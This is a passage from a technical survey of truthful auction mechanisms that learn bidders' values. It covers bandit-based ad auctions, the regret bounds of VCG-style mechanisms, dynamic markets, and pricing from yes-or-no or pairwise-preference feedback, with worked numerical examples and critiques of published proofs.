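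Adding up C/t over all rounds gives C × log T. The total regret of the auction without contexts is therefore of order n^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + C, up to logarithms, and the seller doesn't need to know C. An attack on up to about T^(2/3) rounds, or 10,000 in a million, doesn't change the order of the regret. With contexts, the regret also includes a term of order C/α, because false clicks delay when advertisers start bidding truthfully.

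Real click fraud may not fit this model, since a fraudster sees the ad before clicking on it. If A normally wins, the appearance of B's ad shows that the seller is exploring. If a fraudster clicked only then, every false click would enter the data. At a 7% exploration rate with three ads, each click would distort B's estimate about 43 times as much as in the model. Later trials would still dilute the damage, but much more slowly. The mechanism also does not prevent the older kind of fraud, because an advertiser still pays for false clicks in exploitation rounds.

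### Letting bids influence the trials

The auctions of Xu and colleagues are exploration-separated, and their regret is of order T^(2/3). Abhishek, Jain and Gujar (2020), in *Designing Truthful Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits based Sponsored Search Auctions*, drop the separation to bring regret closer to √T. In their model, each advertiser bids once at the start. An ad's click-through rate is a weighted sum of d user features, and the seller must learn the weights for each ad. Their auction combines a UCB-style learning rule with the random rebates that Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins introduced in 2010. As before, the rebates make the auction truthful only if the learning rule is monotone.

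Abhishek and colleagues prove welfare regret of order n² × √(dT) × log T, compared with n × √(dT) × log T when nobody lies. They call the extra factor of n the price of truthfulness, and it arises because the seller discards data. The ads take turns, and the seller learns about an ad only in its own turn. If some other ad still needs testing, the seller shows the most promising ad and ignores the click. Up to n − 1 of these rounds can pass for each round that adds data.

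A factor of three for three advertisers is smaller than the 2009 factor of T^(1/6), which is 10 at a million rounds and keeps growing, but the constants in the newer bound are very large. For the paper's simulation, with seven advertisers, four features and a million rounds, the bound in the proof is roughly 300 million, even though regret can't exceed one million.

The argument for truthfulness also has a gap. Abhishek and colleagues prove monotonicity for a simpler rule that drops trailing ads for good, and they omit the proof for the main rule because they consider it similar. But the simpler rule's proof doesn't cover a case that can arise under the main rule, where an ad that the seller sets aside for one user can return for the next. A higher bid can then win an ad an extra trial, and if the user doesn't click, the ad's estimated click rate falls, which can make it lose a later round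 that it would otherwise have won.

The simpler rule eventually shows every user the same ad, so its regret can grow in proportion to T. In the running example, it would end up showing A even to desktop users and lose 0.055 per round from then on. In the simulation with 256 user profiles, however, its regret, averaged over 40 runs, was about a fifth of the main rule's.

Both did far better than an earlier explore-then-commit mechanism by Gatti, Lazaric and Trovò. With more than seven advertisers, that mechanism's free phase would have lasted longer than the million rounds simulated. The simulation assumed honest bids and measured only regret, so it does not show how much the rebates would make payments vary.

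### Truthful one round at a time

Zhang and Luo (2024), in *Online Learning in Contextual Second-Price Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, require a weaker form of truthfulness, in which honest bidding is best for an advertiser who cares only about the current round. The seller sees the context and the competing ads, predicts the click-through rates without using the current bids, and runs a second-price auction weighted by the predictions. An advertiser who looks ahead may still overbid to get a new ad tested.

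Zhang and Luo don't think it is reasonable to require truthfulness across rounds here, because outside factors such as users' queries partly determine the contexts. These factors make the future harder to predict, but an advertiser with a promising new ad can still expect to profit from demonstrating that it performs well.

They measure revenue regret against the same auction run with the true click-through rates. The seller has a set of candidate predictors, one of which must be exactly right. With M candidates and at most n ads per round, they achieve regret of order √(nT log M), and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than order √(nT), even without contexts. This doesn't contradict the T^(2/3) bound of Devanur and Kakade, which applies only to auctions that are truthful across all rounds.

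Without contexts, the regret of Zhang and Luo's auction is of order n√(T log T). The bound for Feng, Liaw and Zhou's UCB auction multiplies √T by the sum of 1/(click-through rate) over the ads. In the running example, that sum is 10 + 5 + 20 = 35, while Zhang and Luo's factor n is 3.

The guarantee holds for any bids, even those of an adversary who knows the algorithm, but the benchmark is computed from the same bids. The guarantee therefore limits the revenue a seller loses by not knowing click-through rates, but not the revenue it loses when advertisers bid less. If every advertiser bid half its value, the benchmark would be half as high, and the seller could have no regret while earning half of what truthful bidding would bring.

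The first method to achieve the √T rate must track every candidate predictor, which takes too long when there are many. Zhang and Luo offer two practical replacements. One favours predictors that have forecast clicks well, adds a bonus for those that predict high revenue, and keeps the √T rate.

The other is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability, the seller sets one random ad's predicted rate to 1 and all the others to 0, so this ad wins for free regardless of the bids. In the remaining rounds, the seller uses predictions from a standard regression method, which it updates after every round. The regret is of order T^(2/3) × (nR)^(1/3), where R is the regression method's regret in squared prediction error.

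The rate is worse because the price depends on the runner-up's predicted click rate, while an exploitation round gives the seller click data only for the winner, so the seller may have to wait for exploration rounds to correct the runner-up's prediction. Zhang and Luo conjecture that no method built on regression in this way can do better, because such methods never use past bids. This can be an advantage when a third party runs the auction and keeps the bids secret. Past bids still matter indirectly, since they determined whose clicks the seller saw.

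In a synthetic test with 10,000 rounds, 5 to 10 ads per round and 128 features per ad, the optimistic method had the lowest regret over four random seeds. Epsilon-greedy, tested with exploration rates between about 5% and 19%, came second. Both clearly beat random predictions and equal predictions for all ads. Without its bonus, the optimistic method did about as badly as random predictions. The bids were mostly random numbers between 0.1 and 1, so the test measures how well the methods learn but not how advertisers would respond to them.

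### A shortlist before the auction

Large platforms can't run their best prediction model on millions of ads while a user waits, so a fast model first picks a shortlist of k ads, and the accurate model predicts click-through rates only for those k. In *Truthful Bandit Mechanisms for Repeated Two-stage Ad Auctions*, Li, Liu and colleagues study a seller who has to learn which ads to shortlist and always runs a second-price auction among them. They prove that any such mechanism that is truthful on average over the predictions has welfare regret of order T in some markets.

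The obstacle exists even when the seller has nothing left to learn. In their example, the seller shortlists two of three ads:

- Ad 1 has a predicted rate of 0.8 half the time and 0.001 otherwise.
- Ad 2 has a rate of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.
- Ad 3 always has a rate of 0.32.

If everyone bids 1, the best shortlist is ads 1 and 2, and ad 1 wins 70% of the rounds. If advertiser 1 raises its bid to 1.5, the best shortlist becomes ads 1 and 3. Ad 3 is a steadier rival than ad 2, so ad 1 now wins only 50% of the rounds. A truthful mechanism can't allow an ad to win fewer rounds because its advertiser bid more.

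Li and colleagues count showings here, but advertiser 1 gets more clicks with the higher bid, 0.40 per round instead of 0.28. The conclusion still holds for advertisers who care about clicks, but because of the price. If advertiser 1 values a click at 1.2, it gains 0.32 per round by bidding honestly. If it bids 1.1 instead, it faces ad 2 rather than ad 3 and gains 0.336. With known distributions, VCG payments that also charged for changes to the shortlist would remove the incentive to underbid, but the model fixes the second-price rule.

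Li and colleagues get regret below order T by measuring it against a lower benchmark. They use a shortlisting method by Goel and colleagues that gives each ad a score based on the upper end of its predicted click rates and picks the k ads with the highest bid times score. Once an ad is on the shortlist, its bid can't change which other ads are on it, so the auction is truthful. The method guarantees at least (e − 1)/(2e), or about 32%, of the best possible welfare. An explore-then-commit mechanism that is truthful for every sequence of predictions can achieve regret of order T^(2/3) against that 32%.

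A seller could have no regret by this measure and still lose two thirds of the achievable welfare forever. The guarantee seems pessimistic, though, because regret against 32% of the optimum was often negative in Li and colleagues' experiments. They therefore measured regret against the shortlisting method itself.

A second mechanism stops exploring once the shortlist is clear and has regret of order log T against the same benchmark. It requires the seller to know each advertiser's value in advance, to within a margin that depends on how close the scores are. The mechanism builds the shortlist from those prior values and ignores the bids until the final auction. It remains open whether a truthful mechanism could achieve regret of order √T against the lowered benchmark without such knowledge.

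## From 2020: bidders who do not know their own values, and three kinds of regret

Kandasamy and colleagues designed a mechanism for the customers of a shared computing cluster, who report after every round what the service was worth to them. The mechanism can serve several customers at once, and it sets final prices in each round, whereas the 2007 auction sets them retrospectively. They also proved how quickly the guarantees take hold and how much regret is unavoidable.

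### Three regrets that add up

Kandasamy and colleagues compare T rounds of their mechanism with T rounds of a VCG mechanism that knows all the expected values. They measure three shortfalls:

- welfare regret, the shortfall in total value
- each bidder's regret, the shortfall in its own profit
- the seller's regret, the shortfall in payments received minus the cost of providing the service

In the running example, the seller earns 0.60 less in a free exploration round than under the benchmark, and the bidders gain 0.37 more. The difference, 0.23, is the welfare regret. The seller's regret and the bidders' regrets always add up to the welfare regret because payments cancel.

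A seller can therefore push its own regret below zero by overcharging, or push the bidders' regret below zero by giving everything away. To rule out both, Kandasamy and colleagues track the largest of three numbers: n times the welfare regret, the bidders' total regret and the seller's regret. They call this the VCG regret.

### Spaced trials and a choice of price

The mechanism runs in cycles. Each cycle starts with K free rounds, enough to give every bidder every possible allocation once. In the example, K is 3. The q-th cycle then has about (5/6) × K × √q paid exploitation rounds. The first cycle has 3 free rounds and 2 paid ones, and the 7,000th has 3 free rounds and 209 paid ones. A million rounds contain about 7,030 cycles and 21,000 free rounds. The share of free rounds falls roughly as t^(−1/3), much as in epsilon-greedy, but the free rounds are scheduled rather than random. The seller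 doesn't need to know T.

The seller averages each bidder's reports for each allocation and computes upper and lower confidence bounds around each average. In exploitation rounds, it chooses the outcome with the highest total of upper bounds.

The VCG price for a bidder is the highest total value the others could get without it, minus the total value they get now. Both totals are uncertain, so the seller uses bounds on them. Seller-favouring prices use an upper bound for the first and a lower bound for the second, so they err on the high side. Bidder-favouring prices use the opposite bounds and err on the low side.

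Suppose the three averages are exactly right and each has a margin of 0.05 on either side. The seller also knows that going without the item is worth nothing.

| Prices | A pays | B and C each pay | Revenue | Bidders' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Seller-favouring | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Bidder-favouring | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

A wins in every row, so welfare is always 0.80. The price rule moves 0.25 per round from one side to the other.

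The charges to B and C look odd. B's presence does not make A worse off, so B's true VCG price is zero. But the seller-favouring formula charges B 0.10, because it values A's item at 0.85 with B absent and at 0.75 with B present. Under bidder-favouring prices, the seller pays B 0.10.

After a million rounds, the published formula gives a margin of 0.05 if the seller uses only reports from free rounds. The margin is wider in earlier rounds. Over the million rounds, bidder-favouring prices would cost the seller about 350,000 of its 600,000 benchmark revenue. With seller-favouring prices, an honest B would lose about 134,000, although it rarely wins outside the free rounds.

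A seller of a single item could charge only the winner, which would reduce the shift to about 69,000 in either direction. Kandasamy and colleagues presumably did this in their simulation, since every losing bidder gained.

### What the mechanism guarantees

The seller must also choose whether to learn only from reports in free rounds, as exploration-separated auctions do, or from all reports. The table gives the rates Kandasamy and colleagues prove, omitting logarithmic factors. S is the number of different allocations a bidder can receive.

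| Reports used | Most a bidder can gain by lying | Most an honest bidder can lose | VCG regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rounds only | K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | n² × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) |
| All rounds | n × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | √(S × T) | n² × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) |

Seller-favouring prices multiply the honest bidder's possible loss by n. The other columns don't depend on the price rule.

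When the seller uses only free rounds, the limit on what a bidder can gain by lying holds whatever the other bidders do. A bidder's reports can't change what the seller learns about its rivals, because everyone gets the same free trials regardless of the reports. They also can't change the first part of its price, so they affect its profit only through the outcome the seller picks. Under VCG prices, a bidder profits most when the seller picks the outcome that maximises the bidder's true value plus the others' estimated values. With honest reports, the seller does this except for the error in its estimate of that bidder's value, so a lie can at best undo that error.

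If the seller learns from every round, a lie can also change who gets the later trials, and therefore what the seller learns about the other bidders. The guarantee then holds only if the other bidders are consistent, meaning that their reports for a given allocation always come from the same distribution. A rival that always reports half its value meets this condition, but not if it starts exaggerating halfway through.

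In return, the seller learns far more about the usual winner. In the example, the margin around A's value falls from 0.05 to about 0.004 after a million rounds. In a simulation with ten bidders, one item and 3,000 rounds, about a fifth of them free, using all reports gave better average results over 50 runs on every measure. The simulation measured regret but did not test false reports.

Bidders who know their values can submit them once at the start. If the seller learns only from free rounds, the mechanism is exactly truthful for them. With prices that favour bidders, they also never lose money.

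For everyone else, the guarantee limits the gain from lying relative to T, and the constants are large. In the running example, the theorem limits the gain to about 275,000 over a million rounds, which is more than A's honest profit. Over a billion rounds, the limit is about 33 million, which is a sixth of A's profit but nearly 80 times the value of B's free items. The 2007 auction's bound was about 2% of B's profit after a billion rounds, but that auction had given away 23% of its items, while this one gives away about 0.2%. In practice, B could hardly gain anything close to the limit, because it would have to pay about 0.80 for items worth 0.60 to it.

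### Why honest bidders do not remove the bound

Kandasamy and colleagues prove that for T of at least 128n, every algorithm has an expected VCG regret of at least

(1/50) × (n − 1)^(4/3) × T^(2/3)

in some market. They assume that all bidders report honestly, so the obstacle can't be a matter of incentives. It lies in the price.

In the running example, A should pay B's expected value. But the best allocation always gives the item to A, so the seller learns nothing about B. An ordinary bandit algorithm can stop testing B once A is clearly better, but a seller who wants to charge the right price has to keep testing B to learn its expected value, not just that it is lower than A's.

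Suppose B's expected value is either 0.60 or 0.61. Telling these apart takes on the order of 10,000 trials, and each trial gives up about 0.2 of welfare, for a total of 2,000. If the seller skips the trials, it must set A's price without knowing which value is right. In at least one of the two cases, the price is off by 0.005 or more, which costs either A or the seller at least 5,000 over a million rounds. Over T rounds, both losses are of order T^(2/3) when the two possible values differ by T^(−1/3).

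The published proof uses a market with many customers. One arrangement serves all n of them and is worth 1/2 to each. Each of n other arrangements excludes one customer and is worth either 1/2 or slightly more to each of the rest. Serving everyone is best in both cases, but the correct prices are zero in the first case and positive in the second. The seller can learn which case holds only by excluding a customer, and each round spent doing so loses almost half a unit of welfare. Each price depends on the values of the n − 1 other customers, so the possible error in total payments grows quickly with n.

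The mechanism's rate matches the lower bound in T but not in n: the rate grows as n^2 and the bound as n^(4/3). The constants are also far apart. For three bidders and a million rounds, the lower bound is only about 500.

The 2009 bound for ad auctions has the same power of T, but it arises because exact truthfulness forces the seller to ignore the bids when deciding what to test. The 2020 proof doesn't require truthfulness or use Myerson's payment formula, which the 2009 proofs rely on. It uses a statistical argument about two markets that the seller can't tell apart without incurring substantial regret, and it gives a lower bound only for the largest of the three regrets.

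Relaxing truthfulness therefore helps with one bound but not the other. The randomised ad auctions of 2010 have welfare regret of order √T, which is consistent with the 2020 result because nobody bounded the separate losses of their bidders and seller. Zhang and Luo's revenue regret, also of order √T, covers only the seller's side. A seller can achieve regret below order T^(2/3) if only one side's regret matters, but not if both sides must do about as well as they would under VCG.

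### Markets that change with each sale

In the settings so far, selling to A today does not affect what B's item is worth tomorrow. In many markets it does. For example, a cloud customer that gets good service this month may bring more traffic next month.

Economists describe such a market as a Markov decision process. The market is in one of several states, and the current state and the seller's allocation determine the probabilities of the next state. Bergemann and Välimäki's dynamic pivot mechanism handles this case if the seller knows those probabilities. In *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022), Qiu, Lyu and colleagues gave the first algorithm that learns such a mechanism without prior knowledge. The VCG price is again the difficulty, because to set bidder i's price the seller has to learn the best policy for an imaginary market without bidder i. The algorithm's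 regret is of order T^(2/3), with a matching lower bound. But the market in this model restarts from an initial state after every episode, which limits how long a bad decision or a lie can do damage.

*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) drops the restarts. Its benchmark is a VCG mechanism for long-run averages. The seller follows the policy with the highest average welfare, and each bidder pays the highest average welfare the other bidders could have had without that bidder, minus their average welfare under the chosen policy.

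The learning seller changes its policy and prices only between episodes, which grow longer over time. The market takes time to settle after each change, so the seller charges nothing during a short mixing phase. It then charges fixed prices during a much longer stationary phase. At the end of the episode, it solves n + 1 optimisation problems, one to update the policy and one to update each bidder's price. As in the 2020 mechanism, the prices can favour the seller or the bidders.

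Exploration here never fades. The seller considers only policies under which every combination of state and allocation takes up at least a share f of all rounds in the long run. This keeps it informed about the imaginary markets it needs for the prices, and it stops a lying bidder from steering the market away from some states for good. It also costs welfare in every round. If ε measures that cost per bidder, the welfare regret is, up to logarithms and constants that depend on the market, of order

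n × (ε × T + f^(−1/3) × T^(2/3)).

The bounds for the seller and for the bidders together are n times as large. With a fixed ε, all three bounds therefore grow in proportion to T, and efficiency holds only up to an error of order nε. The other two guarantees hold in the long run: an honest bidder's average profit isn't negative, and lying doesn't raise a bidder's average profit if the others report consistently.

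Leon and Etesami add that a seller who knows T can set ε to about T^(−1/3) and reduce all three regrets to order T^(2/3). This seems too optimistic, because unless all allocations are equally good, a smaller ε requires a roughly proportionally smaller f, which makes the factor f^(−1/3) grow with T. With ε at about T^(−1/3), the theorem's bound is of order T^(7/9). The best choice of ε, about T^(−1/4), lowers it to T^(3/4). A sharper proof might still reach T^(2/3).

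The analysis also assumes that, whatever the seller does, the market can jump from any state to any other in a single round with at least some fixed probability, so the effects of any allocation die out exponentially fast. The assumption excludes the kind of lasting damage that makes a market without restarts hard, such as a customer leaving after bad service and never returning.

The algorithm can be expensive for bidders at the start. As written, it charges every bidder 1, the highest possible value, throughout the first stationary phase, and the first mixing phase has length zero. With three bidders, ten states, a minimum jump probability of 0.05, f = 0.01 and a failure parameter of 0.05, that stationary phase would last about 53,000 rounds, which is consistent with the long-run guarantee, but few bidders would stay.

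### Asking which of two options is better

In both mechanisms, bidders report a number after each round, but a household that lets the grid operator turn down its heating may not be able to put a dollar value on the discomfort. In Robertson and Koyejo's auction, the subject of the next section, bidders answer only yes or no. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, ask each participant which of two allocations it prefers.

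They assume that honest answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close. A household chooses the cheaper of two options 73% of the time if it costs the household 1 dollar less, and 95% of the time if it costs 3 dollars less. Each household's cost is a weighted sum of d known features of the allocation, and the planner has to learn the weights. A standard method from experimental design picks the most informative pairs to ask about. It needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different pairs, asked repeatedly, even if there are infinitely many possible allocations.

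The planner then runs a VCG mechanism in reverse, paying households for the burden they take on. Suppose the grid needs a reduction of 15 kWh. A reduction of x kWh costs 0.1x² dollars for household 1 and 0.2x² dollars for household 2. The cheapest split is 10 kWh from household 1 and 5 kWh from household 2, which costs them 10 and 5 dollars. Without household 1, household 2 would have to supply all 15 kWh at a cost of 45 dollars. Household 1 therefore receives the 40 dollars that its participation saves household 2. By the same rule, household 2 receives 12.50 dollars.

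(The printed payment formula compares with the others' lowest cost over all feasible allocations, including those that put the whole burden on household 1. Household 1 would then have to pay 5 dollars. The proof that honest participants don't lose works only if the comparison leaves household 1 out, as the example does.)

A single learning error controls all the guarantees. Let E be the largest error in the planner's estimate of how much more one allocation costs a household than another, when that household answers honestly. With high probability:

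- No household can gain more than E by lying, whatever the others answer.
- No honest household loses more than E by taking part.
- If all are honest, the total cost exceeds the minimum by at most about n × E.

The same argument limited lying in the 2020 mechanism. VCG payments align a household's interest with the planner's, except for the planner's error E about that household. A household can therefore gain at most E by lying, and an honest household can lose at most E by taking part. After m questions per household, E is of order d/√m, up to logarithms.

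For repeated allocation, Landolt and colleagues reuse the timetable of Kandasamy and colleagues and get order T^(2/3) for the gain from lying, an honest household's loss and the welfare regret. Of the three regrets from 2020, they keep only welfare regret. In the question rounds, the planner pays each household its highest possible cost. These payments cancel out of welfare, and there is no bound on what the planner spends compared with an informed VCG mechanism.

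They tested the method on a simulated electricity market in which households adjust heating and cooling. Each household had 15 possible allocations, and the grid needed 15 kWh per event. Each household's cost parameters were drawn between 0.1 and 0.5, and a lying household answered as if each of them were higher or lower by a fixed amount. For comparison, the planner also ran a pay-as-bid auction, which pays each household its estimated cost. The table shows the largest gain from lying in 20 runs, after 1,000 questions.

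| Shift in the household's cost parameters | Pay-as-bid | VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

Bidders who overstated their costs clearly profited under pay-as-bid but gained almost nothing under VCG. Lying could still be profitable under VCG when bidders were asked few questions. In a separate run of 2,000 rounds with honest answers, average welfare regret fell at about the predicted rate of T^(−1/3).

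The experiment covers four simple lies, and its honest answers came from the same Bradley–Terry model that the planner used for its estimates. Real households may not fit that model. The planner also has to know how often each household answers carelessly, because a careless household looks like one that cares little about the difference between the options. Landolt and colleagues suggest measuring this by offering the same allocation at two different payments and counting how often the household picks the higher payment.

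## 2023: an epsilon-greedy auction that asks only yes-or-no questions

Robertson and Koyejo designed their auction for customers who order digital goods such as generated pictures. Even after seeing a picture, few people could say exactly how much it was worth to them, but most could say whether it was worth at least 50 cents. The auction therefore asks only whether an item was worth at least a stated price. It keeps the free random trials of the 2007 auction but takes yes-or-no answers instead of numerical reports and charges final prices instead of retrospective ones.

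### How a round works

Values lie between 0 and 1. In round t:

1. Each bidder has a request, and the seller will fill one of them.
2. With probability eta_t, the seller explores. It picks a bidder at random, fills that bidder's request for free, and draws a comparison price uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Otherwise the seller exploits. It estimates how much each bidder would value its own request, fills the one with the highest estimate, and charges the second-highest estimate.
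4. The recipient looks at the item and answers whether it was worth at least the comparison price. The seller then updates its estimates.

The comparison price is drawn uniformly in exploration rounds but not in exploitation rounds, which affects how the seller can use the answers.

Nobody pays the comparison price. Economists have measured willingness to pay since 1964 with a related procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. A person names a bid, the experimenter draws a random price, and the person buys at that price if the bid is higher. A false bid can therefore cost the person money. But the method requires people to judge an item before they buy it, which Robertson and Koyejo's customers can't do. They answer after they have received the item, and a false answer affects them only through the seller's later estimates.

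### Why the yes rate equals the average value

If an item is worth u to a bidder, a uniform price between 0 and 1 falls at or below u with probability u. A bidder who received an item worth 0.7 therefore says yes with probability 0.7. Averaged over all the items the bidder might receive, the probability of a yes is the average of u, which is the bidder's expected value mu. Robertson and Koyejo write this as

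mu = ∫₀¹ P(u ≥ c) dc,

where c is the comparison price.

Suppose A's pictures are worth 0.9 half the time and 0.7 half the time, so their expected value is 0.8. A says yes to every price up to 0.7, to prices between 0.7 and 0.9 half the time, and to no price above 0.9. The yes rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The same argument works for each type of request. The seller can code yes as 1 and no as 0, then fit an ordinary regression of the answers on features of the request, as if the answers were the values themselves. With enough data, the fitted line gives the expected value of each request if expected value is a linear function of the features.

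Other fields use the same idea. In *Estimating features of a distribution from binomial data*, Lewbel, Linton and McFadden (2011) work from data that show only whether each hidden value exceeds a threshold set by the experimenter. They apply this to surveys in which people say whether they would pay a given amount for a public good, such as protecting an endangered species.

The comparison prices have to cover the whole range. Surveys often use only a few amounts, and *Robust and Efficient Estimation of Potential Outcome Means under Random Assignment* (2020) notes that the answers then identify only a lower bound on the average. If the seller asked A only about prices of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, the yes rates would be 100%, 100%, 50% and 0%. Since A's yes rate can only fall as the price rises, its expected value must lie between 0.625 and 0.875, but more answers at these four prices would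 not narrow these bounds.

### What the simpler answers cost

A yes-or-no answer usually contains less information than a number. The values of A's pictures have a variance of 0.01, while its answers have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the seller needs 16 times as many answers as numerical reports to estimate A's expected value equally well. Regret rises only by a factor of about 2.5, because it grows with the cube root of the variance when the seller balances trials and errors optimally. Its order in T is unchanged.

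Asking only yes-or-no questions loses no information in the original running example, where an item is worth either 1 or 0. A yes at any price above 0 means that the item was worth 1.

The seller could waste fewer questions by asking about prices near A's actual values. Lau and Scarlett (2026), in *Order-Optimal Sequential 1-Bit Mean Estimation in General Tail Regimes*, analyse a method that first finds roughly where the values lie and then concentrates its questions there. For values with standard deviation σ and no heavy tails, it estimates the mean to within ε using on the order of σ²/ε² answers, plus a few more for the initial search. Numerical reports would need the same order. If the seller fixes all its thresholds in advance, it needs at least on the order of λσ/ε² answers, where λ is half the width of the range in which the mean could lie. For A, with σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, this is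 five times as many, ignoring constants.

Lau and Scarlett (2026), in *Non-Adaptive 1-Bit Mean Estimation*, prove that questions fixed in advance can do as well as adaptive ones if they can ask whether a value lies in any of several separate ranges. But a customer would then have to say, for example, whether a picture was worth either 10 to 20 cents or 50 to 60 cents, which is hardly easier than naming a number.

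Yes-or-no questions also leave the bidder better informed than the seller. After ten free pictures, A has seen ten values and knows its own average to within about 0.03, while the seller has only ten answers and an estimate that is typically off by about 0.13. If bad luck with the comparison prices has pushed the seller's estimate for A below its estimate for B, A can tell that the seller is wrong and answer yes to every question until the estimate recovers.

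### Two yardsticks for a profitable lie

Robertson and Koyejo call a mechanism asymptotically truthful if a bidder can gain at most o(T) by lying over T rounds when the others are honest. The 2007 definition by Nazerzadeh and colleagues is stricter because it compares this gain with the profit the bidder would make by being honest.

Robertson and Koyejo's proof comes close to the stricter standard even though they claim only the weaker one. Their main theorem requires that

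Delta_1 + … + Delta_T = o(eta_1 + … + eta_T) = o(T),

where Delta_t is the expected estimation error. The total error must become negligible compared with the number of exploration rounds, which must in turn become negligible compared with T. Since the gain from lying is at most a fixed multiple of the total error, it is also negligible compared with the number of free items. If a bidder's expected value is a positive constant, its honest profit grows at least in proportion to the free items it receives, so the auction passes the 2007 test too.

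The two conditions differ for a bidder whose items become less valuable over time. If the exploration rate and the expected value both fall as t^(−1/3), the bidder's free items are worth only about T^(1/3) in total, while estimation errors can still add up to order T^(2/3). Nazerzadeh and colleagues' condition would then fail because it compares the errors with the value of the free items, but Robertson and Koyejo's could still hold because it compares them with the number of exploration rounds.

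### The limit on lying

The first step of the main theorem is that no bidder can gain more than six times the total error by lying, as long as the others are honest. Like the 2007 proof, this one compares the liar with its honest self in the exploitation rounds:

- **Rounds that only the liar wins.** If the bidder had been honest, its estimate would have been no higher than the best rival's. The item can be worth at most Delta_t more than that honest estimate. The lie may also have changed what the seller knows about the rival, which can lower the price by up to 2 Delta_t. The profit is therefore at most 3 Delta_t.
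- **Rounds that only the honest bidder wins.** The honest bidder never pays more than the seller's estimate of its value. It can lose at most Delta_t, and the liar may avoid this loss.
- **Rounds that both win.** The liar can have lowered the price by at most 2 Delta_t.

Adding the three amounts gives a limit of 6 Delta_t per round (the constant in the 2007 proof was ten). Robertson and Koyejo describe this limit as a constant factor worse than the one for the 2013 version of the earlier auction, because their prices don't correct past errors. But because the prices are final, a bidder can't leave with an unpaid item, so the limit doesn't need an extra term for that.

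Honest bidders are willing to take part for the same reasons. An honest winner pays at most its own estimated value, so on average the overcharges add up to no more than the total error. Each bidder also receives 1/n of the free items, and under the theorem's condition the value of these items eventually exceeds the overcharges.

The theorem takes the requests as given, so it doesn't cover customers who change their requests to mislead the seller. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that fake accounts could collect free items, as in the 2007 auction. They also assume that a bidder's values don't depend on the other bidders or on past allocations, and they leave out collusion.

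### From errors to regret

An exploration round loses at most 1 of revenue, the highest possible value, and an exploitation round loses at most Delta_t. Revenue regret against the second-price benchmark is therefore at most

(eta_1 + … + eta_T) + (Delta_1 + … + Delta_T).

Welfare regret has a similar limit, with the error term doubled.

The rate of regret depends on how quickly the seller learns. By round t, each bidder has had on the order of t × eta_t / n free trials. If the error shrinks as the square root of the number of trials, apart from a logarithm, it is of order

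√(n log t / (t × eta_t)).

The two sums balance when eta_t is about (n log t / t)^(1/3). Both are then of order (n log T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which for fixed n is the familiar T^(2/3) rate up to a logarithmic factor.

With an exact balance, however, the errors don't become negligible compared with exploration, as truthfulness requires. Robertson and Koyejo therefore explore slightly more, at the rate

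eta_t = t^(−1/3) × (n log t)^((1+2h)/3),

where h is any number above zero. (They call it epsilon.) The extra exploration adds only a logarithmic factor to the regret. They prove that the rate works for the linear model, in which each bidder's expected value is a weighted sum of known features of its request. If the linear model is wrong, the errors can stop shrinking, and the theorem no longer applies.

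Faster learning would reduce the regret to order √T. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of trials, again apart from a logarithm, it is of order n log t / (t × eta_t). The two sums then balance when eta_t is about √(n log t / t), and each is of order √(nT log T).

Such fast learning is possible when values contain no noise. Suppose every picture is worth exactly 0.8 to A, and the seller asks A about 100 uniform comparison prices. A says yes to every price up to 0.8 and no to every price above it. The highest price A accepts and the lowest price A rejects are about 0.02 apart on average, so their midpoint is very close to 0.8. Doubling the number of questions would halve this gap. The seller would have to use the gap instead of the plain yes rate, which would still be off by about 0.04 after 100 questions.

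If A's pictures are worth 0.9 or 0.7, the seller has to learn how often each value occurs, because there is no single boundary to find. It can do so only by counting. Lau and Scarlett prove that any method asking one yes-or-no question per item needs at least on the order of σ²/ε² answers to estimate a mean to within ε, once ε is small compared with σ, even if every question depends on all the earlier answers. The worst-case error after N answers is therefore at least of order σ/√N. Lau and Scarlett also quote an error formula for averaging a fixed set of numbers from compressed messages, which gives a squared error of order σ/N + 1/N² for numbers between 0 and 1. The error therefore falls as 1/N only when σ is zero.

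The noise would slow the seller's learning even if customers reported numbers. An image generator rarely gives two customers, or the same customer twice, equally good results, so T^(2/3) is the relevant rate for most goods of this kind. Robertson and Koyejo note that the 2009 lower bounds make it unclear whether adaptive learning would help. The 2020 bound by Kandasamy and colleagues fits their auction better because it doesn't depend on exact truthfulness.

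### Which answers the seller can use

Several checks that aren't in Robertson and Koyejo's paper show how much the theorem depends on where the answers come from. The first concerns exploitation rounds, where the comparison price isn't uniform. The expected value is the area under the whole curve of yes rates, and the yes rate at one price gives only a single point on that curve.

Suppose the seller uses the price it charges as the comparison price and pools all the answers. Let A's pictures be worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, so their expected value is 0.7. B's items are still worth 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its yes rate is 0.6 at any price. In exploration rounds, A says yes 70% of the time. When A wins an exploitation round, the price is about 0.6, so A truthfully says yes only 40% of the time. Each win therefore tends to lower A's estimate, until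 it falls below B's and B starts winning.

After that, A's estimate stays near 0.6. New exploration answers push it up, A wins a few rounds, and the answers from those rounds push it down again. The two effects balance when A wins one exploitation round for every two of its free trials:

(2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.4)/3 = 0.6.

As free trials become rare, A almost never wins, although it is the best bidder and everyone is honest. The seller loses 0.1 of welfare in nearly every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

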